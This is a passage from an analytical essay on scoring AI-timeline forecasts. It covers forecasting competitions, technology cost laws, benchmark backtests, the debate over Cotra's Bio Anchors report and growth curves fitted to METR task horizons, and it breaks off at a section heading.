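People remember the spectacular cases, so a few famous curves can't show whether simple models usually forecast better. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (2015), by Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, provides broader evidence from 32 papers with 97 comparisons between simple and complex methods. No paper's evidence favoured complexity on balance, and in the 25 papers that reported numbers, complex methods had 27% larger errors on average.

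Armstrong had recommended simple methods for decades, which is a reason for some caution about how he and Green chose papers and labelled methods. They also defined a method as simple if the people who use its forecasts can easily understand it, which is different from having a short description or few parameters. A long list of plain rules could count as simple by their definition, while a short equation from stochastic calculus might not.

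The M competitions, organised by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, avoid some of these problems. Entrants forecast many series without seeing the outcomes, and the organisers then compare the errors. The first competition, published in 1982, used 1,001 series and found that sophisticated methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones, though later competitions gave a different result.

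In the 2018 M4 competition, entrants forecast 100,000 series from areas such as finance, industry and demography. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a simple method that gives recent observations more weight. His errors were nearly 10% smaller than those of the main benchmark, which averaged three versions of exponential smoothing. But complexity alone didn't help, since all six entries that used only machine learning did worse than that benchmark.

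Entrants in the 2020 M5 competition forecast Walmart's sales for the next 28 days. The data consisted of 42,840 related series, ranging from sales of individual products in single stores to total sales. The winning entry averaged several machine-learning models and had errors about 22% smaller than those of the best simple benchmark, which used exponential smoothing. Only 415 of the 5,507 teams, or 7.5%, beat that benchmark, although many of the weaker entries probably came from people with little experience.

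These results are consistent with the score from Bayes' theorem. Smyl's network learned most of its parameters from many series at once, so the penalty for its complexity is spread across them. If a model takes a million bits to describe and covers 100,000 series, the penalty is 10 bits per series, which slightly better predictions of each series can make up for. If the same model covered only a single series of twelve points, its predictions of those points would have to make up for the whole million bits, which is impossible.

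Someone forecasting AI timelines usually has one short series and little else to learn from, so the older evidence for simple methods is probably more relevant than M4 and M5. But none of this evidence tests long-range forecasts. Even for yearly series, the M4 forecasts extended only six years ahead.

### Technology costs

Studies of technology costs are more relevant to AI forecasting because they test simple growth curves over longer periods. For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy and colleagues collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronics and energy equipment. They compared six formulas by repeatedly fitting each one to the data up to some year and forecasting later costs.

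Of the formulas tested, Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time total past production doubles, gave the best forecasts. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, was close behind. Two other formulas combined two explanatory variables but were no more accurate than Wright's law.

Moore's law and Wright's law did about equally well because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially. If production grows by a constant percentage each year, it also doubles at regular intervals, so the two laws predict the same costs. The backtest therefore couldn't show whether costs would fall faster if a government doubled production early, as Wright's law predicts, or keep falling at the same rate, as Moore's law predicts.

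J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond asked how large the errors of such forecasts should be. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), they treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift: each year it falls by the same average amount, plus a random shock that is never undone. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, and we estimate the drift from $m$ past yearly changes, the variance of a forecast $\tau$ years ahead is

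$$\sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future shocks, which add up year by year. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. The table shows the result for ten past changes and yearly shocks of about 10%.

| Years ahead | Share of variance from the drift estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | a factor of 1.1 |
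| 5 | 33% | a factor of 1.3 |
| 10 | 50% | a factor of 1.6 |
| 30 | 75% | a factor of 3.0 |

The two sources of error are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the historical record. For longer forecasts, uncertainty about the trend is the larger source. Farmer and Lafond tested their approach on 53 technologies and found that the errors of past forecasts were close to what the theory predicted, after allowing for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs.

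This is the best evidence here that a simple model can also estimate its own errors realistically, but it has two qualifications. Researchers are more likely to have long cost records for technologies that succeeded than for abandoned ones. The formula also assumes that the average rate of improvement never changes, so it doesn't allow for the kind of break that made the doomsday equation fail.

### AI benchmark scores

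Forecasters have also backtested models of AI progress, mostly using scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks. They sorted the language models by release date into four groups of about equal size. To predict each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups.

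Two methods predicted scores directly, one from a model's release date and the other from the computation used to train it. Both used an S-shaped curve, since scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. The other four methods first predicted a general measure of ability with a straight line, then converted it into a score with an S-shaped curve. The measure was either an Elo rating, which comes from users choosing between the answers of two models, or PC-1, a single number summarising a model's results on several benchmarks. The table gives each method's typical error (the root mean square) in predicting the scores of the best models of their time, in percentage points.

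| Method | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The most and least accurate methods both had four fitted parameters, while the direct methods had two, so counting parameters would not have identified the best method. The extra step helped when it used a good measure of ability and added information from other data. The comparison included no naive forecast, such as assuming that the best score will stay the same, so we can't tell how much any of the methods improved on one.

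Pimpale and colleagues then made real forecasts with the Elo method, because ratings were available for more of the leading models. They predicted that by January 2026 the best systems would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and that systems with a basic setup would solve 54%. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a score of about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time. The forecast for the best systems was about six points higher than that score, a difference within the typical error of the backtest.

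A larger study gives clearer evidence about simplicity. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models to estimate how well a model initially trained with a given amount of computation can score after further training. They fitted a boundary that 98% of models would fall below, using data from one period, such as July to September 2024, and tested it on the next three months. They did this three times, and the last test period ended in March 2025.

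They compared four shapes for the boundary. A constant ignores computation. A step function has a separate level for each range of computation. A sigmoid is a simple S-shaped curve, and a spline is a more flexible curve that includes the sigmoid as a special case. The loss in the table is a proper score for this kind of boundary, and lower is better. The coverage error is the average gap between 98% and the share of models that fell below the boundary.

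| Shape | Loss in the fitting period (× 1,000) | Loss in the next period (× 1,000) | Coverage error in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.35 | 6.23 | 3.6 points |
| Steps | 4.01 | 5.00 | 2.8 points |
| Spline | 4.00 | 4.92 | 2.4 points |
| Sigmoid | 4.08 | 4.93 | 2.2 points |

The simplest shape did worst because it left out something important. The spline fitted the old data slightly better than the sigmoid, but on new data their losses were nearly equal and the sigmoid had the smaller coverage error. A score for both simplicity and fit should reward this pattern, although the difference between the sigmoid and the spline is small. An error of 2.2 points is less impressive than it sounds, since only 2% of models were supposed to exceed the boundary.

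Zhang and colleagues made the test easier by checking only amounts of computation that occurred in both periods. Even so, new models exceeded the boundary for difficult mathematics problems more often than expected, because developers had found better ways to train models with the same amount of computation. The boundaries for four of the other five benchmarks were fairly stable.

Backtests like these depend on the historical record, and *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found serious problems with it. The project began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and turned into an audit of the data. Few systems had records of both their abilities and the resources used to build them. New versions of a benchmark didn't always use the same scale as the old ones, and many results came from a few sources. As with ancient population figures, twenty data points from a few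 related sources can contain much less information than twenty independent ones, so a likelihood that treats them as independent will overstate the evidence.

### How far ahead the evidence reaches

The AI backtests cover very short periods. Pimpale and colleagues say that some of their test windows lasted only two months and that they have little evidence about longer forecasts. Longer tests are difficult because a benchmark can no longer measure progress once most models score near the top. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the best scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, close to the level of human experts.

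Researchers have tried to get around this by combining benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale and found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They extended this trend in a straight line for three years, to October 2028. They also used their scale to predict METR's time horizons and reported a close match ($R^2$ = 0.85). But they chose the test models at random instead of by date, so newer models could help to predict older ones. The result supports the scale as a measure of ability, but it is little evidence of how well the straight line will forecast.

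*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicts the abilities of new models by comparing them in pairs with older reference models, and it varies the age of the reference models. For science tasks and models from early 2026, the average squared error was 0.25 with reference models from late 2025, 0.47 with models from early 2025 and 10.39 with models from 2023. Using reference models about two years older multiplied the squared error by about 40 and the typical error by more than six. This method doesn't extrapolate a trend, so the figures don't apply directly to timeline models, but they show that accuracy over a few months can be a poor guide to accuracy over a few years.

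Most successes in this record are forecasts of the near future, or of quantities that changed at a steady rate for decades. The doomsday equation was accurate for about 33 years, but the population only doubled in that time. AI abilities change much faster than population did, so a forecast a few years ahead may already go far beyond the range of the data. A forecast of AGI in ten years extends sixty times as far ahead as the shortest windows in the benchmark backtests. Nobody can run a ten-year backtest on MMLU scores yet, because the series starts with GPT-3's result, which is only six years old.

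## The compute model of Jacob Cannell and the dispute over Bio Anchors

Jacob Cannell thought that the longer history of brains and neural networks could already separate good timeline models from bad ones. In 2022 he proposed a model with a single equation and claimed that it was simpler and fit the past better than the best-known AI forecast of the time, Ajeya Cotra's "Bio Anchors" report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who also expected advanced AI soon, disputed much of the argument.

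### Capability from training compute

According to Cannell, the capability of a brain or an artificial neural network depends mainly on how much computation goes into its learning:

$$\text{capability} \propto P = C \times T$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations in each learning step and $T$ is the number of steps. For animals, Cannell counts the time from birth to maturity as training. A roundworm has about 10,000 synapses (connections between nerve cells), each of which can act about 100 times a second, and it matures in about 100,000 seconds. Multiplying the three numbers gives $10^{11}$ operations. He made such estimates for eight brains or parts of brains and nine artificial networks, including these:

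| System | Training compute (operations) | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | $10^{11}$ | Worm behaviour |
| DQN | $4 \times 10^{15}$ | Atari games |
| Honey bee | $10^{17}$ | Bee behaviour |
| AlexNet | $5 \times 10^{17}$ | Labelling images |
| Lizard | $10^{19}$ | Lizard behaviour |
| CLIP | $10^{21}$ | Many visual tasks |
| Owl monkey's visual cortex | $10^{21}$ | Primate vision |
| Cat | $2 \times 10^{21}$ | Ambush, play |
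| Raven | $2 \times 10^{22}$ | Tools, plans |
| VPT | $5 \times 10^{22}$ | Minecraft |
| GPT-3 | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | Many language tasks |
| Human language areas | $10^{24}$ | Human language |
| Human brain | $10^{25}$ | General intelligence |

The figure for humans depends on a conversion factor that could easily have been different. Cannell estimates that a brain's synapses perform about $10^{14}$ operations a second, and he counts each as worth about 100 computer operations. Without that factor of 100, his estimate for a human growing up would be only $10^{23}$ operations, fewer than GPT-3's training took.

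To check the model, he needed a separate ranking of the same systems by intelligence. He imagined a committee of experts producing one, but he ranked the systems himself. The order of the six whole brains seemed obvious to him. He placed CLIP, an image network from OpenAI, between a monkey's visual cortex and a human's, because it recognised images about as well as people on many tests. For language, he cited brain-scan studies in which the internal activity of language networks closely matched that of people's language areas. He thought most people would put DQN near a bee or a lizard, and VPT near a cat.

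Readers disagreed with some of these placements. Cannell first wrote that VPT played Minecraft as well as expert humans. After an organiser of a Minecraft AI competition objected, Cannell changed the claim to say VPT could craft diamond tools. The organiser still rated VPT well below a cat. Another reader found DeepMind's Gato, a single network trained on games, text and robot control, less capable than a typical lizard. Cannell put Gato closer to a raven, without looking up how much compute it had used. In his table, a raven has 2,000 times the training compute of a lizard.

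Cannell argued that even a weak correlation between compute and intelligence would give his model an enormous posterior probability, because the model is so simple and hundreds or thousands of further systems would show the same pattern. His data support much less. Six brains can be ranked in 720 ways, so predicting the right ranking gains 9.5 bits over random guessing. If everyone agreed on the ranking of all 17 systems and the model predicted it correctly, it would gain 48 bits. But a sensible rival model would do better than random guessing. Cannell's own estimates of each brain's storage capacity rank the six brains in the same order as compute does, so a model based on capacity would also gain 9.5 bits.

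A full description of the model would also include a rule for deciding which systems the equation covers, and that rule is hard to state briefly. At the bottom of his table, Cannell listed the computers that secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum from 2018 to 2022, which used about $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations, 5,000 times as many as a human brain, but learned nothing. The model excludes them because it covers only successful systems with sufficiently flexible and efficient learning methods.

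### From compute to a date

Cannell got dates from the equation by extending published trends in the compute used to train leading AI systems, which he slowed to allow for physical limits on computer chips. The resulting curve reached the compute of a roundworm in the mid-1990s, a honey bee between 2012 and 2016, a raven between 2016 and 2024, and a human between 2026 and 2032. He thought each project with human-level compute would have some chance of producing an AGI, though he didn't expect the first to succeed, and that the chance would rise as compute went further beyond the human level.

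He then considered what could break the trend. Computer clock speeds had risen steadily until about 2006, when chips ran into physical limits, and anyone who had extended that line would have been badly wrong. He thought a similar failure was unlikely here because the next generation of chips could already supply $10^{25}$ operations for tens of millions of dollars. Companies might also prefer narrow systems to general ones, which he thought could delay AGI by years but not decades. After adjusting for these risks, he gave AGI a 75% chance by 2032. That estimate depends partly on his judgement as well as on the equation.

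The remaining risk was that human brains have some special design that more compute can't replace. Cannell compared this idea with his own by asking which one made the history of AI more surprising. People had seen chess, then vision, then language as signs of something special in human intelligence, but in each case AI had made rapid progress using more compute and methods that were mostly already known. This is an informal likelihood comparison, because he gave no probabilities, and he chose the milestones after seeing how they turned out. Robots had lagged, which he explained separately by the difficulty of fitting enough computing power into a robot's body.

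### Bio Anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) estimates when someone will be able to afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, which released it as a draft. Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, puts its length at over 200 pages with appendices. Scott Alexander went through the calculation in *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten.

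Bio Anchors assumes that a human brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second and that an artificial network would need ten times as many to do the same work. It gives six estimates of the compute needed to train such a system with 2020 methods. Three of them depend on the "horizon", which is roughly how long the system must act before it learns whether it did well, because each lesson takes more compute when the horizon is longer.

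| Basis of the estimate | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human's experience from birth to adulthood | $10^{24}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes | $10^{30}$ | 20% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours | $10^{33}$ | 30% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of years | $10^{36}$ | 15% |
| All animal brains throughout evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

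(The weights add up to 90%.)

At the 2020 price of about a dollar for $10^{17}$ operations, a training run of $10^{33}$ operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra assumed the price would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the number of operations needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach \$1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years. The training run implied by each estimate becomes affordable when its falling cost meets the rising budget. Combining the estimates gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

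Cannell's figure of $10^{25}$ operations is close to the estimate in the first row of the table. In effect, he based nearly his whole forecast on that estimate, which Cotra considered the least likely and gave only 5% of the weight.

### Cannell's argument and Kokotajlo's replies

Cannell argued that Bio Anchors isn't really a Bayesian model. He thought a Bayesian model needs an explicit likelihood and a prior that at least penalises complexity, as Solomonoff's does. He couldn't find a likelihood in Bio Anchors. Its probabilities came from weighing the six estimates by plausibility, without checking how probable each would have made earlier AI results.

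Kokotajlo replied that people normally use "Bayesian model" in a different sense that certainly includes Bio Anchors. He has a point, since weights that express someone's degrees of belief are Bayesian probabilities. But Bio Anchors still lacks a likelihood. A scorer could treat Cotra's weights as priors and update them on past results, which would turn Bio Anchors into the kind of model Cannell wanted.

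Cannell then claimed that Bio Anchors would have failed such a test. He said it would greatly overestimate the compute used by networks that see as well as primates or handle language as well as the language areas of the human brain. Kokotajlo first responded that both models retrodict the progress of deep learning about equally well. In another thread he granted that Cannell's model did better, but complained that Cannell had made little effort to show it.

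They also disagreed about the horizon. Cannell called the concept ill-formed and argued that if it affected the compute needed for training, researchers would have found it when they studied how performance depends on compute. Kokotajlo also doubted the concept, but he rejected the appeal to what researchers hadn't reported and asked for an argument about the concept itself. He thought the main problem with Bio Anchors was that Cotra's numbers were too cautious. With the numbers he preferred, the same method gave a date in the 2020s for transformative AI.

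Kokotajlo found the point about vision the most promising. It is hard to deny that AI systems see well, whereas people can keep arguing about whether they match a bee or a raven. He asked Cannell to work out the mathematics in a separate post. Cannell added more evidence that artificial and biological vision were comparable, but he didn't do the calculation. He said he would first have to study Bio Anchors more closely, since he hadn't looked at it while writing his own post. Neither of them calculated a likelihood for either model.

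### A rough test on vision

For a network with $10^{15}$ parameters and the shortest horizon, Bio Anchors requires $10^{30}$ operations, roughly as if compute grew with the square of the number of parameters. According to Cannell, an owl monkey's visual cortex has about a thousandth of the capacity of a human brain, which corresponds to $10^{12}$ parameters. At the same scaling, a network of that size would need about $10^{24}$ operations. CLIP needed $10^{21}$, so if it matches a monkey's visual cortex, Bio Anchors overestimated the required compute by a factor of about 1,000.

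A defender of the report could reply that its shortest horizon is a few minutes, while a network can learn from an image immediately. If the horizon for an image is 100 times shorter, the requirement falls to $10^{22}$ and the overestimate is only a factor of ten.

Cannell's model assigns the monkey's visual cortex the same $10^{21}$ operations that CLIP used, so it has no error here. To convert the other model's error into bits, we also have to decide how large an error to expect from each model. For the table, we assume that errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with the same spread for both models.

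| Typical error | Cannell's lead if Bio Anchors is off by 1,000 | Lead if it is off by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 10 | 6.5 bits | 0.7 bits |
| A factor of 100 | 1.6 bits | 0.2 bits |

Cannell's lead could be 90 to 1 or almost nothing, depending on two numbers that neither model specifies. He was probably right about the direction, since Bio Anchors overestimates the compute needed in both cases. But the test doesn't cover longer horizons, because recognising an image doesn't require a long horizon. Somebody could accept the result, lower all three neural-network estimates, and still believe that a system able to run a company needs a million times more training than one that recognises images.

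Cannell's model also has a simpler equation, but that equation ranks brains and doesn't produce a date. A fair comparison of the two forecasts' simplicity would have to count his trends in compute, his estimate for the human brain and his adjustments for risk, along with Cotra's trends and weights. Nobody has measured the full description of either forecast.

### Yudkowsky's objection

A year before Cannell's post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, had argued that no comparison with biology could predict when AGI would arrive. Much of the essay is an imagined conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* estimated the brain's computing power at $10^{13}$ operations a second. (Solomonoff had made his own AI forecast in 1985, by laying out a series of milestones and using a simple growth equation to estimate how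 quickly AI would advance once machines could do the research themselves.)

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* treats the date of AGI as depending on three factors: the available computing power, knowledge of how to build AI, and the computing power required at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate the first from a graph, but Yudkowsky thought that Moravec knew almost nothing about the other two and that ignorance of either was enough to ruin the forecast.

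Yudkowsky also saw no reason to trust a forecast of AGI based on the brain's computation more than one based on its power consumption. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Machines use power very differently from brains, and he argued that they use computation differently too.

This objection applies to Cannell's model as much as to Cotra's. Cannell's best answer is retrodiction. If compute ranks brains and networks correctly and power consumption doesn't, we have a reason to treat the two measures differently. The vision and language comparisons are some evidence of this, though they rest on Cannell's judgement of which systems are equally capable. They also cover only networks built with the methods of the 2010s and early 2020s, so they can't show that a future method will need as much compute.

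Holden Karnofsky, who was running Open Philanthropy, defended the report in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He said its main value was as a soft upper limit on the arrival date of transformative AI, and that Yudkowsky had mistaken it for an attempt to pinpoint that date. He argued that once somebody can afford to build transformative AI by brute force, somebody will probably do so or find a cheaper way. A new method could therefore make AI arrive earlier without undermining the argument. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply and doubted that brute force would work at all. He suspected that scaling up GPT-3's design would stop producing gains not far beyond GPT-3.

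A soft upper limit is harder to score than a median. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, Bio Anchors will have been 22 years off if read as a central estimate, but correct if read as a soft upper limit. Karnofsky quotes a passage in which Cotra recommends reading her probabilities as "a rough central estimate", so it is reasonable to score them as stated. Cannell gave AGI a 75% chance by 2032, and Cotra gave transformative AI about 10% by 2031. If we ignore the differences in date and definition, Cannell scores 2.9 bits better than Cotra if it happens and 1.8 bits worse if it doesn't.

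Yudkowsky used Moravec as a cautionary example, but people disagree about what Moravec predicted. Yudkowsky thought Moravec had forecast strong AI for about 2010, when supercomputers would reach $10^{13}$ operations a second (they did so in 2008). Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra on her report, replied in the comments that Moravec seemed to mean some time between 2010 and 2030. He quoted Moravec's projection that a \$10 million supercomputer would have the necessary power before 2010 and a \$1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. Kokotajlo pointed to a section of Moravec's book headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. Karnofsky read the forecast as 2010 to 2020.

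If Yudkowsky is right about the date, the first well-known forecast of this type missed by more than 16 years. If the date was 2028, the forecast could still come true. Because it didn't clearly state a date and a probability, we can't learn much from it about its method, even after nearly forty years.

Karnofsky thought that, even on his own reading, Moravec's forecast was impressive for one made decades ahead, compared with the common view in 1988 that such AI was nowhere in sight. But transformative AI hadn't arrived yet, so he and Yudkowsky were each judging Moravec's forecast partly by their own. Karnofsky expected transformative AI around 2060, and Yudkowsky expected it sooner.

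### How the inputs fared

Alexander returned to the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, with more than five years of data available. He relied on John Crox's analysis of Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model. Cotra's assumptions about spending and the price of compute were fairly close, even though AI budgets had grown enormously. She had left out the growing length of training runs and greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%.

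Together, these assumptions implied that effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, the median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

At these rates, the choice of horizon matters less than Cannell and Kokotajlo's exchange suggests. Changing it from hours to years means training needs 1,000 times more compute. Making up that difference takes 5.4 years at the growth rate Cotra assumed and 2.9 years at the actual rate.

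Yudkowsky had expected a new method to replace deep learning before Cotra's median date. Alexander thinks that none has appeared so far and that the relationship between compute and performance has mostly held. He thinks Yudkowsky was still right to expect AI earlier than Cotra did, but that the reason turned out to be faster progress with deep learning.

Cannell's model has no term for algorithmic progress. He thought new ideas were easy to come by and hardware was expensive, so he expected algorithms to keep up with the available compute. His earlier date came from a lower estimate of the compute required, while Crox's came from faster growth. AGI around 2030 would fit both forecasts, so it wouldn't show that Cannell was right about how much compute AGI needs.

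The 200% figure is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates for language models, in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. A rate of 200% a year falls in that range, since it implies a halving time of 7.6 months. However, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed to match the abilities of earlier systems fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The result depends on whether one measures progress at the frontier or the compute needed to catch up with it.

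### What a test in 2020 could have found

Cotra admitted that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any other. She relied mainly on a measurement of the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy at labelling images, which fell by a factor of about 44 between 2012 and 2019. She also knew of a few other measurements.

| Rate | Halving time | Yearly gain in efficiency |
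|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption (midpoint) | 30 months | 32% |
| Image labelling, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 68% |
| Optimisation software, 1996–2017 | 13 months | 90% |
| Six other areas of computing | 13–36 months | 26–90% |
| Later estimate for leading AI systems | 7.6 months | 200% |

A simple retrodictive test would have shown that Cotra's assumption didn't fit her main source. At her rate, the compute needed to match AlexNet would have fallen by a factor of 7 in seven years, but it actually fell by a factor of 44. She chose the slower rate deliberately, because researchers can optimise directly for a standard image-labelling test but not for a transformative system that doesn't exist yet. She also thought such a system might require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

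Correcting the rate to fit the image data would have closed only about 30% of the gap between her assumption and the later estimate, measured in halvings per year. None of the rates in her sources was as high as 200%. According to Alexander, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet, where researchers had already made most of the easy gains.

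Somebody might have been able to collect better data before Cotra wrote. MIRI cites an estimate of about 200% a year for 2012 to 2023, and most of that period had already passed by then. A researcher in 2020 could perhaps have detected the faster rate in records of early language models, but would have had only a few years of them. Cannell's proposed test on vision wouldn't have found the error, because it checks how much compute an ability requires, not how quickly that requirement falls.

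People who examined the model's structure came closer. The blogger Nostalgebraist observed that a model could look complicated but depend on one or two inputs. His main concern was Moore's law, the trend towards cheaper computing, but he mentioned in passing that the forecast for algorithms was based on very little. In 2022 Alexander entered the measured rate of algorithmic progress in image labelling into Cotra's spreadsheet and, as Astral Codex Ten reported, the median moved later, to about 2065. He had also changed the weights, lowered the limit on spending and slowed the fall in computing prices, and those changes outweighed the faster algorithmic progress. He would have had to change the algorithmic rate alone to see how much it mattered.

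Marius Hobbhahn, another reviewer, criticised Cotra for using fixed values instead of probability distributions for inputs like this one. If she had kept 30 months as the central halving time but allowed a typical error of a factor of two, a halving time of 7.6 months or less would have had a probability of about 2%. With the same error but the measured 16 months as the central value, it would have been about 14%.

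## Growth curves fitted to AI task horizons

Cannell and Cotra extrapolated computing power and then had to argue about what AI could do with it. Since March 2025, forecasters have had a more direct measure of what AI can do, the time horizons that METR estimates for leading systems. Several groups have fitted growth curves to these estimates. Curves that fit the past about equally well can reach the same milestone in one year, in ten years, or never.

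### METR's series

To build the series, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 software tasks and timed skilled professionals on most of them. In one of the shortest, which takes 3 seconds, the person picks the shell script out of four file names. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes 8 hours. The researchers then ran each AI system about eight times on each task and fitted an S-shaped curve to its successes:

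$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success, $t$ is the time a human needs, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Each system has its own fitted values of $h$ and $\beta$. When $t$ equals $h$, the probability is one half, so $h$ is the system's 50% horizon.

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240. If the trend continues, the horizon reaches a month of human work (167 hours) around mid-2029. Forecasts like this depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, starting from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1, a doubling time twice as long would delay the one-month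 mark by 4.8 years, while a starting horizon half as long would delay it by 0.6 years.

The paper also contains a real retrodiction. The researchers first measured only systems from 2023 and 2024, whose horizons doubled about every six months. They then wrote 66 very short tasks to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The newer systems, including two added from 2025, had a doubling time of 172 days, which agreed with the trend since 2019 within the margin of error. But when the researchers used only systems from 2024, the doubling time fell to about three months, and they couldn't tell whether that was noise.

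In January 2026 METR revised its tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling times before and after the revision.

| Systems released since | Old tasks (days) | New tasks (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 197 |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

METR's new series of time horizons still uses the old estimates for systems from before 2023. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, which steepened the recent trend. A forecaster who treats each horizon as exact therefore ignores the error that comes from METR's choice of tasks.

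Equal proportional gains in time horizon may also represent unequal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But a curve fitted to roughly 2023 and 2024, when systems crossed that flat stretch, partly reflects how little difficulty rose across those tasks, as well as how fast the systems improved.

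### Three families of curve

In an exponential curve every doubling takes the same time, $T_0$. In the best-known superexponential curve each doubling takes a fixed fraction $\alpha$ less time than the one before, so that $n$ doublings take

$$T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

However large $n$ becomes, this never exceeds $T_0/\alpha$, and the horizon becomes infinite at that date. Solving for the horizon gives

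$$H(t) = H_0\left(1-\frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{-k}, \qquad k = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

where $H_0$ is the horizon at the start. This is the doomsday equation again. Von Foerster's exponent was 0.99, and a 10% reduction per doubling gives 6.58. A sigmoid starts out like an exponential, grows fastest in absolute terms at its inflection point, where it has reached half of its ceiling, and then levels off.

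All three curves in the table start at 1 hour and first double after about four months. The sigmoid has an arbitrary ceiling of 100 hours.

| Months later | Sigmoid (hours) | Exponential (hours) | Superexponential (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.5 | 8 | 10.4 |
| 24 | 39 | 64 | 415 |
| 36 | 84 | 512 | 3.8 million |
| 40 | 91 | 1,024 | infinite |

The exponential curve reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year, after 44 months, and the superexponential curve reaches it after 27. In the first year the highest curve is 1.4 times the lowest, a difference far too small for METR to detect in a single system. METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

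The exponential is a special case of the superexponential, with $\alpha = 0$, so any closer fit from the superexponential has to be weighed against its extra parameter.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. An accompanying timelines model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply.

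The simpler of its two methods extended METR's 80% horizons. It started at 15 minutes, with a doubling time of about 4.5 months, and ran until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland set that threshold at 10 years and Nikola Jurkovic at 1.5 months. They gave exponential growth and superexponential growth (with $\alpha$ at 10%) a probability of roughly 40 to 45% each, and slower growth the rest. The simulation then added a few months for the system to become cheap and fast. Finally, it shortened the whole path because AI would increasingly help with AI research, so even the "exponential" version grew faster than exponentially in calendar time.

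The authors preferred the other method, which began with a forecast for RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems, and then added estimates of the time needed to close the remaining gaps between benchmark tasks and real work.

### titotal's critique

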